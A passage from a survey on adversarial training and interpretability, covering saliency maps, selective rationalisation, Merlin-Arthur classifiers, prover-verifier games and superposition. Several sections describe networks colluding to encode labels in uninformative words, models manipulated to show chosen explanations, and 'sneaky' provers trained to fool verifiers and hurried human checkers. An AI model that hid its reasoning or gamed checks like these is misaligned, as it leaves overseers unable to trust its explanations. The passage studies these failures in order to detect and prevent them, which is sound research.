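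Better masks might help more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with masks made by people, accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar collection rose from 46.6 to 56.8 per cent in one case and from 39.0 to 45.4 per cent in another. But those figures measure how well the network generalises, not whether its maps are faithful.

### A map that never changes

Methods that reward stability assume that two images that look the same and get the same prediction should have the same explanation. But a map can be perfectly stable and explain nothing. As Srinivas and Fleuret showed, adding one function to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. Choose any picture $v$, such as a circle in the middle of the frame, and add

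$$g(x)=v^\top x-\max_k S_k(x)$$

The highest logit then becomes $v^\top x$ for every image, and its gradient is $v$. The map for every photograph is therefore the same circle, and no attack can change it. If the map is computed from the highest logit, the penalty of Levine and colleagues is zero for this network.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that the problem is also practical, because someone who controls the training can make a network produce a chosen map while its predictions stay nearly the same. A constant map can still be correct, however. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, and that gradient describes it exactly, so stability alone cannot show whether a constant map is right.

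Levine and colleagues measure the similarity between explanation maps because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. This is a reasonable way to measure resistance to attack, but it doesn't test whether the maps are faithful to the model.

Boopathy and colleagues' measure offers more protection. Class activation maps add up to the logits, so they must change when the logits do, and the comparison with rival classes ties the maps to the decision. But this determines only the total of each map. Cells in a late layer can draw on large parts of the image, so a network could in principle concentrate its evidence in a corner cell and produce a stable map that has the correct total but highlights the wrong part of the image.

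Sarkar and colleagues checked whether their training had distorted the maps by comparing them with those of an ordinary network. On flowers, the rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.80 for RAR and 0.72 for adversarial training. The high correlation rules out an arbitrary picture like the circle, but a map of one network cannot show what another network uses. In a small test of plausibility, they also asked ten people which method's map was truest to the object, and seven chose theirs for the flowers.

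The strongest case for stability is that it extends the range over which a faithful map is useful. Chen and colleagues give a bound for two images that show the same object against different backgrounds. If $\Delta$ is the change in the background, $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the gradient with respect to the background, and $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient can change, then

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

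Suppose that the background gradient is 0.1 and the change has length 1. With $\kappa=0.2$, the output can change by at most 0.2, so a dark background in the map means that even a sizeable change to the background has little effect. With $\kappa=10$, the limit is 5.1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The bound relies on the true gradient of the probabilities. EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM maps instead, and Chen and colleagues did not prove that this makes $\kappa$ smaller.

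## Adversaries that test the evidence a model offers

The adversaries described so far alter pixels to change either the prediction or the saliency map. Other methods leave the input unaltered. One network selects part of it as evidence, and a second tests whether that part supports the answer. Most of this work deals with text, where the evidence is a few words called a rationale.

### How a selector and a predictor can collude

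Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the basic method, selective rationalisation, in 2016. A network called the selector reads the whole text and picks a few words. A second network, the predictor, sees only those words and outputs the class. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the selector picks word $i$ of a text with $l$ words, and 0 otherwise. In a common version, training adjusts both networks to minimise

$$L_p+\lambda_1\Big|\frac1l\sum_i z_i-s\Big|+\lambda_2\sum_i|z_i-z_{i-1}|$$

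where $L_p$ is the predictor's classification loss and $s$ is the share of words the selector should pick. The last term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. A word that the selector leaves out cannot affect the predictor, which is a firmer guarantee than a saliency map gives.

The weakness is that the two networks share one goal. Take two film reviews:

- Positive: "A slow start, but the acting is superb."
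- Negative: "Good costumes, but the script is dull."

A useful selector would pick "superb" and "dull", but a selector could also pick the full stop from every positive review and the comma from every negative one. The predictor then only has to learn that a comma means "negative". If the selector can recognise the class from the whole text, accuracy is perfect and the rationale is as short as possible, so the objective does not discourage this. The comma is a faithful explanation of the predictor, which received no other input, but it explains nothing about the system as a whole, because the selector had already classified the review.

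In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues called this failure degeneration and found a probable case in beer reviews. When predicting the rating for appearance, the method of Lei and colleagues tended to select colour words, such as "yellow". Yu and colleagues suspected that the selector was encoding its answer by using some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. The method's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier that read the whole review. The evidence is indirect, since drinkers may really prefer some colours.

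Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that such a code can develop from a chance imbalance. Suppose an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop from 55 per cent of positive reviews and 45 per cent of negative ones. Full stops are equally common in both classes, but a selected full stop now comes from a positive review 55 per cent of the time. The predictor learns this slight correlation, and the selector then lowers the loss by picking full stops from positive reviews even more often.

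Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10 per cent of each beer review to show how easily it could learn from uninformative words. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on whole reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, which they took as a sign that the fragments contained little sentiment. However, the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training data. The other predictor had not been trained on fragments, so its low score may partly reflect unfamiliar input, as in pixel flipping.

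### Testing the words left out

If the selector sends only a comma, the real evidence stays behind in the rest of the review. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the class from the unselected words. The selector's objective gains the term

$$\lambda_g\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\}$$

where $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss and $h$ is a margin. The term is zero only if the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least $h$.

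In the positive film review, with $h=0.5$, if the selector picks the full stop, the complement still contains "superb", so both losses are near 0 and the penalty is $0.5\lambda_g$. If it picks "superb", the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the penalty is 0.

Yu and colleagues also tried an "introspective" selector, which first classifies the whole text and then uses the predicted class to choose the words. This makes collusion easier, because the selector already has a predicted class to encode in its choice of words. The table shows the results for beer reviews. Precision is the share of selected words that people had also marked as relevant, measured with the selector picking 10 per cent of the text. The last column comes from a second experiment, which used only the sentences about appearance from each review.

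| Method | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 82.05 | 86.14 | 74.6 |
| With complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 73.2 |
| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 85.8 |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 73.6 |

The introspective selector on its own had the highest accuracy, almost equal to the 87.59 per cent of a classifier that read the full text, but the worst rationales, so high accuracy is not evidence of a good rationale. Adding the third network raised this selector's precision by 17 points and lowered its accuracy by one point. The third network made little difference to the ordinary selector's precision, but when that selector could pick 20 per cent of the words, it found 85.16 per cent of the marked words with the third network and 79.98 per cent without it.

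Even with the third network, the unselected words gave 73 to 74 per cent accuracy, far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two people who saw reviews with the rationale hidden guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0 per cent of the time for the full method and 63.5 per cent for the original.

The complement predictor also has a limitation, because it tests whether the rationale contains the evidence but not whether the predictor uses it. The selector could pick "superb" together with the full stop. The unselected words would then not reveal the label, and the rationale would look sensible, but the predictor might still rely only on the full stop.

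### Making a case for the wrong class

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, attacked the code itself. Their method has a separate game for each class. In the game for "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews, and both aim to make their selection look as if it came from a positive review. A third network, the discriminator $d$, estimates the probability that it did. For equally common classes, the discriminator minimises

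$$-\mathbb E\big[\log d(g^f(X))\mid \text{positive}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log(1-d(g^c(X)))\mid \text{negative}\big]$$

where $g^f$ is the selector for positive reviews (the factual one) and $g^c$ is the selector for negative reviews (the counterfactual one). Both selectors are trained to raise $d$.

Punctuation no longer works as a code, because the counterfactual selector can also pick a full stop in a negative review. Chang and colleagues proved that the counterfactual selector's best strategy is to pick each word as often as the factual selector does, up to the rate at which the word occurs in negative reviews. Suppose "superb" occurs in 20 per cent of positive reviews and 2 per cent of negative ones. If the factual selector picks it whenever it can, the counterfactual selector can pick it only a tenth as often. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a selected "superb" therefore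 comes from a positive review in 20 of 22 cases. A selected full stop gives the discriminator no information.

The proof assumes that words are independent once the class is known, which is false for real text. For example, "superb" means something different after "not." The networks in the experiments could use context, so the theorem only suggests why the method might work.

The method selects evidence for each class, which can be useful when a review has both praise and complaints. But it must select something even when there is little to find. For a beer with a positive rating for appearance, the evidence it selected for a negative rating was a phrase about the beer's thin, watery body, which describes mouthfeel rather than appearance. Chang and colleagues also tested the rationales on people online. For hotel cleanliness, the counterfactual rationales led people to guess the wrong sentiment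 69 per cent of the time, but the selected words were often about another aspect of the hotel.

Liu and colleagues used a different adversary, which picks words from a review to make the predictor output the opposite class. They then trained the predictor to assign each class a probability of 50 per cent when given those words. For example, if the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the adversary picks full stops from negative reviews.

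The attacker can also find real praise in a negative review, but this doesn't teach the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. With the frequencies above, the predictor would receive "superb" from 20 positive reviews with a target of 1 for every 2 negative reviews with a target of 0.5. Its best output is the average, $(20+1)/22$, or about 0.95. A full stop, available in every review, would get only $(1+0.5)/2=0.75$, so the selector does better with real evidence.

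The next table shows how well the rationales matched human annotations of beer reviews when the selectors picked about 10 per cent of the words. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of the words annotators marked that the selector also picked.

| Aspect | Chang and colleagues: two networks, F1 | Chang and colleagues: class-wise game, F1 | Liu and colleagues: two networks, F1 | Liu and colleagues: with attacker, F1 |
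|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

Both adversaries usually helped. The class-wise game failed on aroma, possibly because the marked passages often mixed praise and criticism, while the method picks words for only one side. The two studies' results for the same basic method differ by 6 to 11 points, more than most of the gains, and Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with only one random seed. Their clearest gain was on hotel reviews about service, where the attacker raised F1 from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent.

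Agreement with annotators usually measures only plausibility. It is more informative here because the predictor sees only the rationale. If the predictor is accurate but the rationale matches the annotations poorly, the rationale may be acting as a code. Stronger networks may be harder to control. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the best version that Liu and colleagues tested scored 33.6 for appearance, while the same method scored 57.7 with a small recurrent network.

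### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

None of these methods measures how much information a rationale carries about the class. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on this information from two measurable error rates. Its design comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

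Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of the input, called a feature here, and may answer "don't know". Merlin selects features to make Arthur give the correct class. Morgana selects features from the same input to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them sent the feature. Two quantities describe the outcome:

- **Completeness** is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class for Merlin's feature. It is at least $1-\epsilon_c$ in each class.
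- **Soundness** is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur give the wrong class. It is at least $1-\epsilon_s$ in each class, and "don't know" counts as a success for Arthur.

The bound concerns the average precision of Merlin's features, which here means the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}$$

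If $\epsilon_c=0.05$, $\epsilon_s=0.02$ and $\kappa/\alpha=1$, the precision is at least 0.93. A further formula converts this bound into bits of information. On average, Merlin's features supply at least 0.63 of the one bit needed to know an input's class.

The constant $\alpha$ is the ratio of Morgana's success rate to Merlin's, where Morgana's rate is how often it finds a misleading feature of the kind Merlin uses, among inputs that contain one. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sounder than it is. Dividing by $\alpha$, which is small when Morgana is weak, corrects for this.

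The constant $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, is needed for data like the following. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, and a seventh with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with a different one of those fish in each, and a seventh with all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so no single feature indicates the class, and the precision is 0.5. Yet Merlin and Arthur can use any fruit to signal the first class and any fish to signal the second. This works for six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can exploit it only in the seventh, so both error rates are $1/7$. With $\kappa=1$, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision. The correct value for these pictures is $\kappa=6$, which gives a valid bound of 0.36.

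The complement predictor of Yu and colleagues also fails on the same pictures, because once the selector removes the only fruit in a picture, nothing remains from which to predict the class.

The guarantee thus depends on two numbers that are hard to determine. In the earlier example, a ratio $\kappa/\alpha$ of 10 would lower the bound from 0.93 to 0.78, and a ratio of 50 would lower it to 0.44, which is below chance. Wäldchen and colleagues assumed that both constants are moderate but said they cannot currently confirm this for $\kappa$. They conjectured that Merlin would struggle to find such a code in real data even where one exists. In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the bound always lay below the measured precision, which is consistent with the assumption. It was close to the measured precision for large features but well below it for very small ones.

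They also tested whether the method could expose a hidden bias. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin send one item from each record, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". Without Morgana, the bias stayed hidden because Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they trained Arthur for soundness as well, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination ended.

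For this test, Wäldchen and colleagues removed "relationship" and "marital status" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When these were included, Merlin could use them to signal sex. A highly informative feature is therefore not always the property that matters. The guarantee also applies only to Arthur, so it does not explain an ordinary classifier that reads the whole input.

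In a successor, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), Merlin and Morgana select concepts from a list instead of selecting pixels, and Arthur may again abstain. Concepts are easier for people to read, but another network first has to extract them from the image. The game tests the step from concepts to class but doesn't test the extraction.

### Solutions that a smaller model can check

Language models can offer a written solution as evidence. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that others can check, a property they called legibility. They built on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, and used school mathematics problems with known answers.

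The prover is a large language model that a prompt tells to be either helpful or "sneaky". A helpful prover should write a correct solution, and a sneaky one a wrong solution that looks right. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation in the main experiment. Each round has two stages:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
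2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. A solution earns a reward if the verifier scores it above average and its correctness fits the assigned role. It earns a penalty otherwise.

Both models are then reset to their starting weights, and only the collected solutions carry over to the next round. This is adversarial training of the verifier, with wrong solutions in place of altered images.

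The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with newly trained sneaky provers, which needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

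To test legibility for people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, the game had kept these solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, but no easier, and many more of them were correct.

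However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. In a pilot study with design flaws, the same training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading hurried readers, who found its errors harder to spot.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to make solutions legible without losing accuracy. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a second learns to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. The solver's accuracy did not fall, and the solutions seemed more legible, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

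### Checking an answer without knowing how the model found it

A checkable solution shows that an answer is right, but not how the model reached it. Suppose the problem is to find the total price of 17 tickets at £24 each, and the prover writes that $17\times20=340$, that $17\times4=68$, and that the total is £408. Every step is correct. The prover may have calculated the price this way, or it may have recalled the product from its training data and added the steps because the verifier scores them highly. The reward depends only on the text, the correct answer and the assigned role, so it would be the same in both cases.

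Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explanations from legible solutions. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, correct or not. A legible solution lets a reader check the result without considering how the model reached it. They consider correctness more important when the stakes are high. They also warn that training a model to make its working look convincing may encourage it to hide its intentions, which is partly why they suggest the separate translator.

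Selective rationalisation has a structural advantage here because the predictor sees only the rationale. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so its written steps can influence the answer, but the prover-verifier game doesn't test whether they do. If a separate translator writes the steps, they cannot influence the answer because the solver has already finished.

Other work on checking also tests the answer rather than the reasoning behind it. *Self-Proving Models*, by Amit and colleagues, uses a hand-specified verifier that questions the trained model about each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same idea to people who question a language model, and allows for a checker who makes mistakes. The goal, according to its subtitle, is "verifiability without transparency".

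## Adversarial training and the features inside the network

An explanation can also describe what the units inside a network respond to in general, not just for one input. Researchers often name units, like the entries of a sparse autoencoder, after the images that activate them most. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) showed that such names can be misleading and made an early proposal to correct the problem with adversarial training.

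### A bird detector that ignores birds

Dong and colleagues made ten adversarial copies of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Each copy was meant to make three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) predict the same unlikely class. For every unit, they then compared the photographs that activated it most with the adversarial images that did.

In photographs, one unit in a late layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads. In adversarial images, however, it responded to various objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It did not respond to real birds that the attack had caused the network to classify as something else. The unit's responses therefore matched the predicted class more closely than the content of the image.

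Their remedy was to continue training the networks on the loss

$$\tfrac12 L(x,y)+\tfrac12 L(x^*,y)+0.1\,\|h(x)-h(x^*)\|_2^2$$

where $x^*$ is an adversarial copy of image $x$ and $h$ is the hidden representation in the last convolutional layer. The first two terms train the network to classify both images correctly. The last term penalises any difference between their representations.

To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues took the photographs and the adversarial images that activated each unit most and compared their true classes, counting related classes as partly alike. Before the extra training, the classes matched worst for the units that seemed to have the most specific meanings. Afterwards, they matched well for those units too.

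The last term of the loss directly rewards this improvement, which makes it less surprising. The adversarial images in the test were also made to fool the original networks, not the retrained ones. The table shows that a simple one-step attack on the retrained networks, which changed each pixel value by at most 5 out of 255, was far more damaging.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | After retraining (%) | Retrained, earlier adversarial images (%) | Retrained, new attack (%) |
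|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 | 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 45.7 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

Dong and colleagues also showed five volunteers 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 units and asked which unit in each pair more consistently represented a high-level concept. The volunteers' choices matched the researchers' consistency score in 84 to 89 per cent of cases. This supports the score, but it doesn't show that people understand the units of a retrained network any better.

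### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition offers a reason why a slight alteration can activate a unit or direction that stands for something else. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a model small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

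$$h = Wx,\qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $W_i$ that stores feature $i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stores depends on their sparsity. If the features are nearly always present, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. Superposition works better for sparse features because they rarely occur together. At 90 per cent sparsity, when one feature is present, the other four are all absent about two thirds of the time.

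If all five directions have length 1, the linear readout of the first feature is

$$W_1^\top h = x_1 + 0.31\,x_2 - 0.81\,x_3 - 0.81\,x_4 + 0.31\,x_5$$

because the cosines of 72° and 144° are 0.31 and −0.81. When only the second feature is present, at full strength, the readout of the first is therefore 0.31 instead of zero. The model can remove an error of this size with a negative bias $b$, since the ReLU then cuts the result to zero.

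An attacker can produce a larger error by changing all four other features at once. Raising $x_2$ and $x_5$ by 0.2 and lowering $x_3$ and $x_4$ by 0.2 shifts the readout by $0.2\times(0.31+0.81+0.81+0.31)\approx 0.45$, which is more than the bias removes. If the model had five dimensions and stored the features at right angles, the same changes would not shift the readout.

Larger networks have room for directions that overlap much less, but they may also store many more features. If one feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 1,000 others, an attacker can shift its readout by 0.5 by changing each of the others by 0.01 in the worst direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the readout by less than 0.02. The weak inputs of the linear classifier were vulnerable to the same kind of accumulation, but the overlaps, unlike those inputs, carry no useful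 information about the feature under attack.

The damage also grows with the amount of superposition. If the attacker may change the first feature as well, an alteration of length $\rho$ can shift the readout by $\rho$ times the length of the list of coefficients. That length is 1 for features at right angles. For the pentagon it is

$$\sqrt{1+2\times0.31^2+2\times0.81^2}\approx\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58$$

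The squared error is thus 2.5 times as large, which equals the number of features per dimension. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found that in trained models with many features, vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension and more than tripled as superposition formed.

Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if superposition makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples, a robust model should perform worse, because it has to give up superposition and represent fewer features. It might also be more interpretable. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain these examples without it.

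They also tried adversarial training briefly, using the most damaging attack on a randomly chosen feature. It reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the alteration was 80 per cent as long as the input, which is no longer slight. Because adversarial training was complex and took a lot of computation, they turned to other ways to reduce superposition.

### Fewer features per dimension

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models normally at different levels of sparsity, and then another set on an equal mix of original and attacked inputs. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of its length. They counted the features per dimension by dividing the sum of all squared weights by the number of dimensions, which works if every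 stored feature has a direction of length about 1.

At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary models and were less vulnerable to attack. In one pair of models that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The remaining features were often arranged very similarly in the two kinds of model.

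The number of features per dimension did not fully explain how vulnerable the models were. Robust models were often less vulnerable than ordinary ones with the same amount of superposition. Vulnerability was also lower where the models stored features in opposite pairs. When one feature in such a pair is active, the other's readout is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

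The sum of squared weights is an imperfect count of features because it falls when a model drops features, but also when the model keeps them all and shortens the vectors that represent them. The toy results show that adversarial training reduces this sum and the overlap between features, but the sum alone doesn't show how many features disappear.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network, allowing each autoencoder only 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

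Gorton and Lewis argued that the autoencoder's lower error indicates less superposition. A network with more features in the same space gives the autoencoder more to model, and more features are active in any one image. They could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

The robust network may respond to fewer aspects of an image, which would make its activations vary along fewer directions. An autoencoder with eight active entries would then reconstruct them better than the ordinary network's activations, even if the ordinary network had stored every feature at right angles to the rest. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, but rescaling each unit does not remove correlations between units.

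They also counted how many entries an attack activated. In the last stage, an average image had 126 active entries and an image altered by PGD had 351. This increase is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more entries to describe unfamiliar activations, so the increase is only suggestive.

### When adversarial training adds features

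The effect can also go the other way. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how evenly a network spreads its activity over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation over many images, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F=4$. If one entry has 97 per cent of the activation and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition, so a value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has units. In toy models, the measure from the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct value, which the researchers could calculate from the weights.

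Bereska and colleagues then applied PGD training to networks of different sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. They varied task difficulty by using between two and ten classes.

With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold. With ten classes, it usually reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent in some layers. The effect also depended on network size. On MNIST, single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features no matter how few classes there were, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

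Their explanation is that robustness can come from adding features or from removing them. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks. A small network on a hard task has no room for them, so it keeps fewer features, perhaps with less overlap. Only the second case matches what Elhage and colleagues predicted.

In a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the gain in the deep layers disappeared and the loss in the early layers shrank. They suggested that attacks can easily exploit the simple patterns in early layers, while deep layers can safely add features related to the content of the image.

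Some results don't fit this explanation. With three classes, mild adversarial training sometimes added features and stronger training removed them. Some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, although the explanation predicts the opposite.

An increase in $F$ does not always mean more superposition either. A layer of 512 units that goes from 50 to 200 effective features still has enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparing networks, not for counting their features.

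These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. The two groups also measured different things. Reconstruction error depends on how well a few entries can describe each image, while $F$ depends on how many entries the network uses across all images. A network that uses many features overall but only a few for each image could have both a low reconstruction error and a high $F$.

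### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), an independent researcher, used the toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* to find out which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01, which avoids the problem with the sum of squared weights. At four levels of sparsity from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained model dropped more features than the ordinary one. Both models dropped most features when sparsity was much lower and kept all of them when it was much higher.

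Elimadi suspected that the missing features were the non-robust ones, which help to predict the class of ordinary images but which an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2019 that classifiers rely partly on such features. To test this suspicion, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

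The match is exact, but the design of the data makes it likely. The weak features account for only about 0.3 per cent of the squared signal, so a model loses almost nothing by dropping them. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 to 1.4 here. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so an attack could change it by several times its full size. As in the linear classifier, adversarial training discards features that are weaker than the attack.

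Elimadi also reported that the features the model dropped interfered more with other features than the ones it kept did. This result is harder to interpret, because the formula given for interference compares hidden units with one another instead of features. A dropped feature should also have almost no overlap with the others, since its vector is close to zero.

The experiment makes it plausible that networks become less crowded because they stop representing weak signals. In a real network, however, a weak signal can be meaningful. For example, a faint texture that distinguishes two species of bird could be easy for an attacker to erase, even if an expert would be able to name it.

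### Whether a model that represents less is easier to explain

A model that represents fewer features has fewer to explain, but the explanation is not necessarily better. In the extreme case, a network that represents no features has no superposition and nothing to explain. As with saliency maps, explaining the robust network also does not explain the ordinary network's decisions.

Removing superposition doesn't guarantee monosemantic units either. Suppose a layer with two units stores two features in the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but each unit still responds to both features.

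A network can have fewer features and still have units that are harder to name. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, is an example. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced effective features by up to half. Earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner had shown that it makes units respond to more than one feature, because a feature has to be spread over several units to remain available when some are switched off.

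The best evidence for an improvement is the lower reconstruction error that Gorton and Lewis found. If a list of 16 active entries omits less of a robust network's activity, it describes that network more completely, whether or not superposition is the reason. But people may still be unable to tell what the entries mean. Bereska and colleagues left the link to interpretability open because it needs its own measure, and Elimadi asked whether less superposition makes real networks meaningfully easier to interpret.

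### Asking people to predict a unit's response

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) directly measured how well people understand units. They tested 767 units from nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

Their test resembles forward simulation, but people predict the response of a single unit instead of the network's output. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear between them, and the participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

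The 18 example images were ImageNet photographs in one version of the test and feature visualizations in the other. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels along the gradient to raise the unit's activation. The same procedure is used to check for perceptually aligned gradients, except that it raises a class score instead of a unit's activation.

If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mainly show birds, and a person cannot easily tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky. In principle, a synthetic image, optimized by gradient ascent to activate the unit, can isolate the pattern that matters. A further term in the objective keeps several images of the same unit from looking alike. With ordinary networks, however, simple gradient ascent tends to produce adversarial patterns, so researchers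 shift and rotate the image slightly during optimization. Robust networks have fewer adversarial directions, so their synthetic images should be more coherent.

The results partly confirmed this. With synthetic images, people predicted the units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than those of an ordinary one. They also predicted the robust network's units significantly better than those of every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet, for which researchers originally developed the method. Participants chose between real photographs, so the improvement concerns how the units respond to natural images, not just how attractive the synthetic ones look.

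Natural examples were much more helpful than synthetic ones for every model, including the robust one. With natural examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and most differences between the models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had treated a difference of ten percentage points as large enough to matter in practice, and concluded that no model was better by enough to matter. Adversarial training thus made synthetic examples more useful, but it did not make the units much easier to understand from natural examples, which were the best explanations available.

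Two of the nine models were versions of CLIP, which uses contrastive training to learn to match images with captions. They showed no overall advantage, although their later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones. Unlike some other contrastive losses, CLIP's is not designed to produce separate, nameable features. The CLIP models were also trained on different data from the ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

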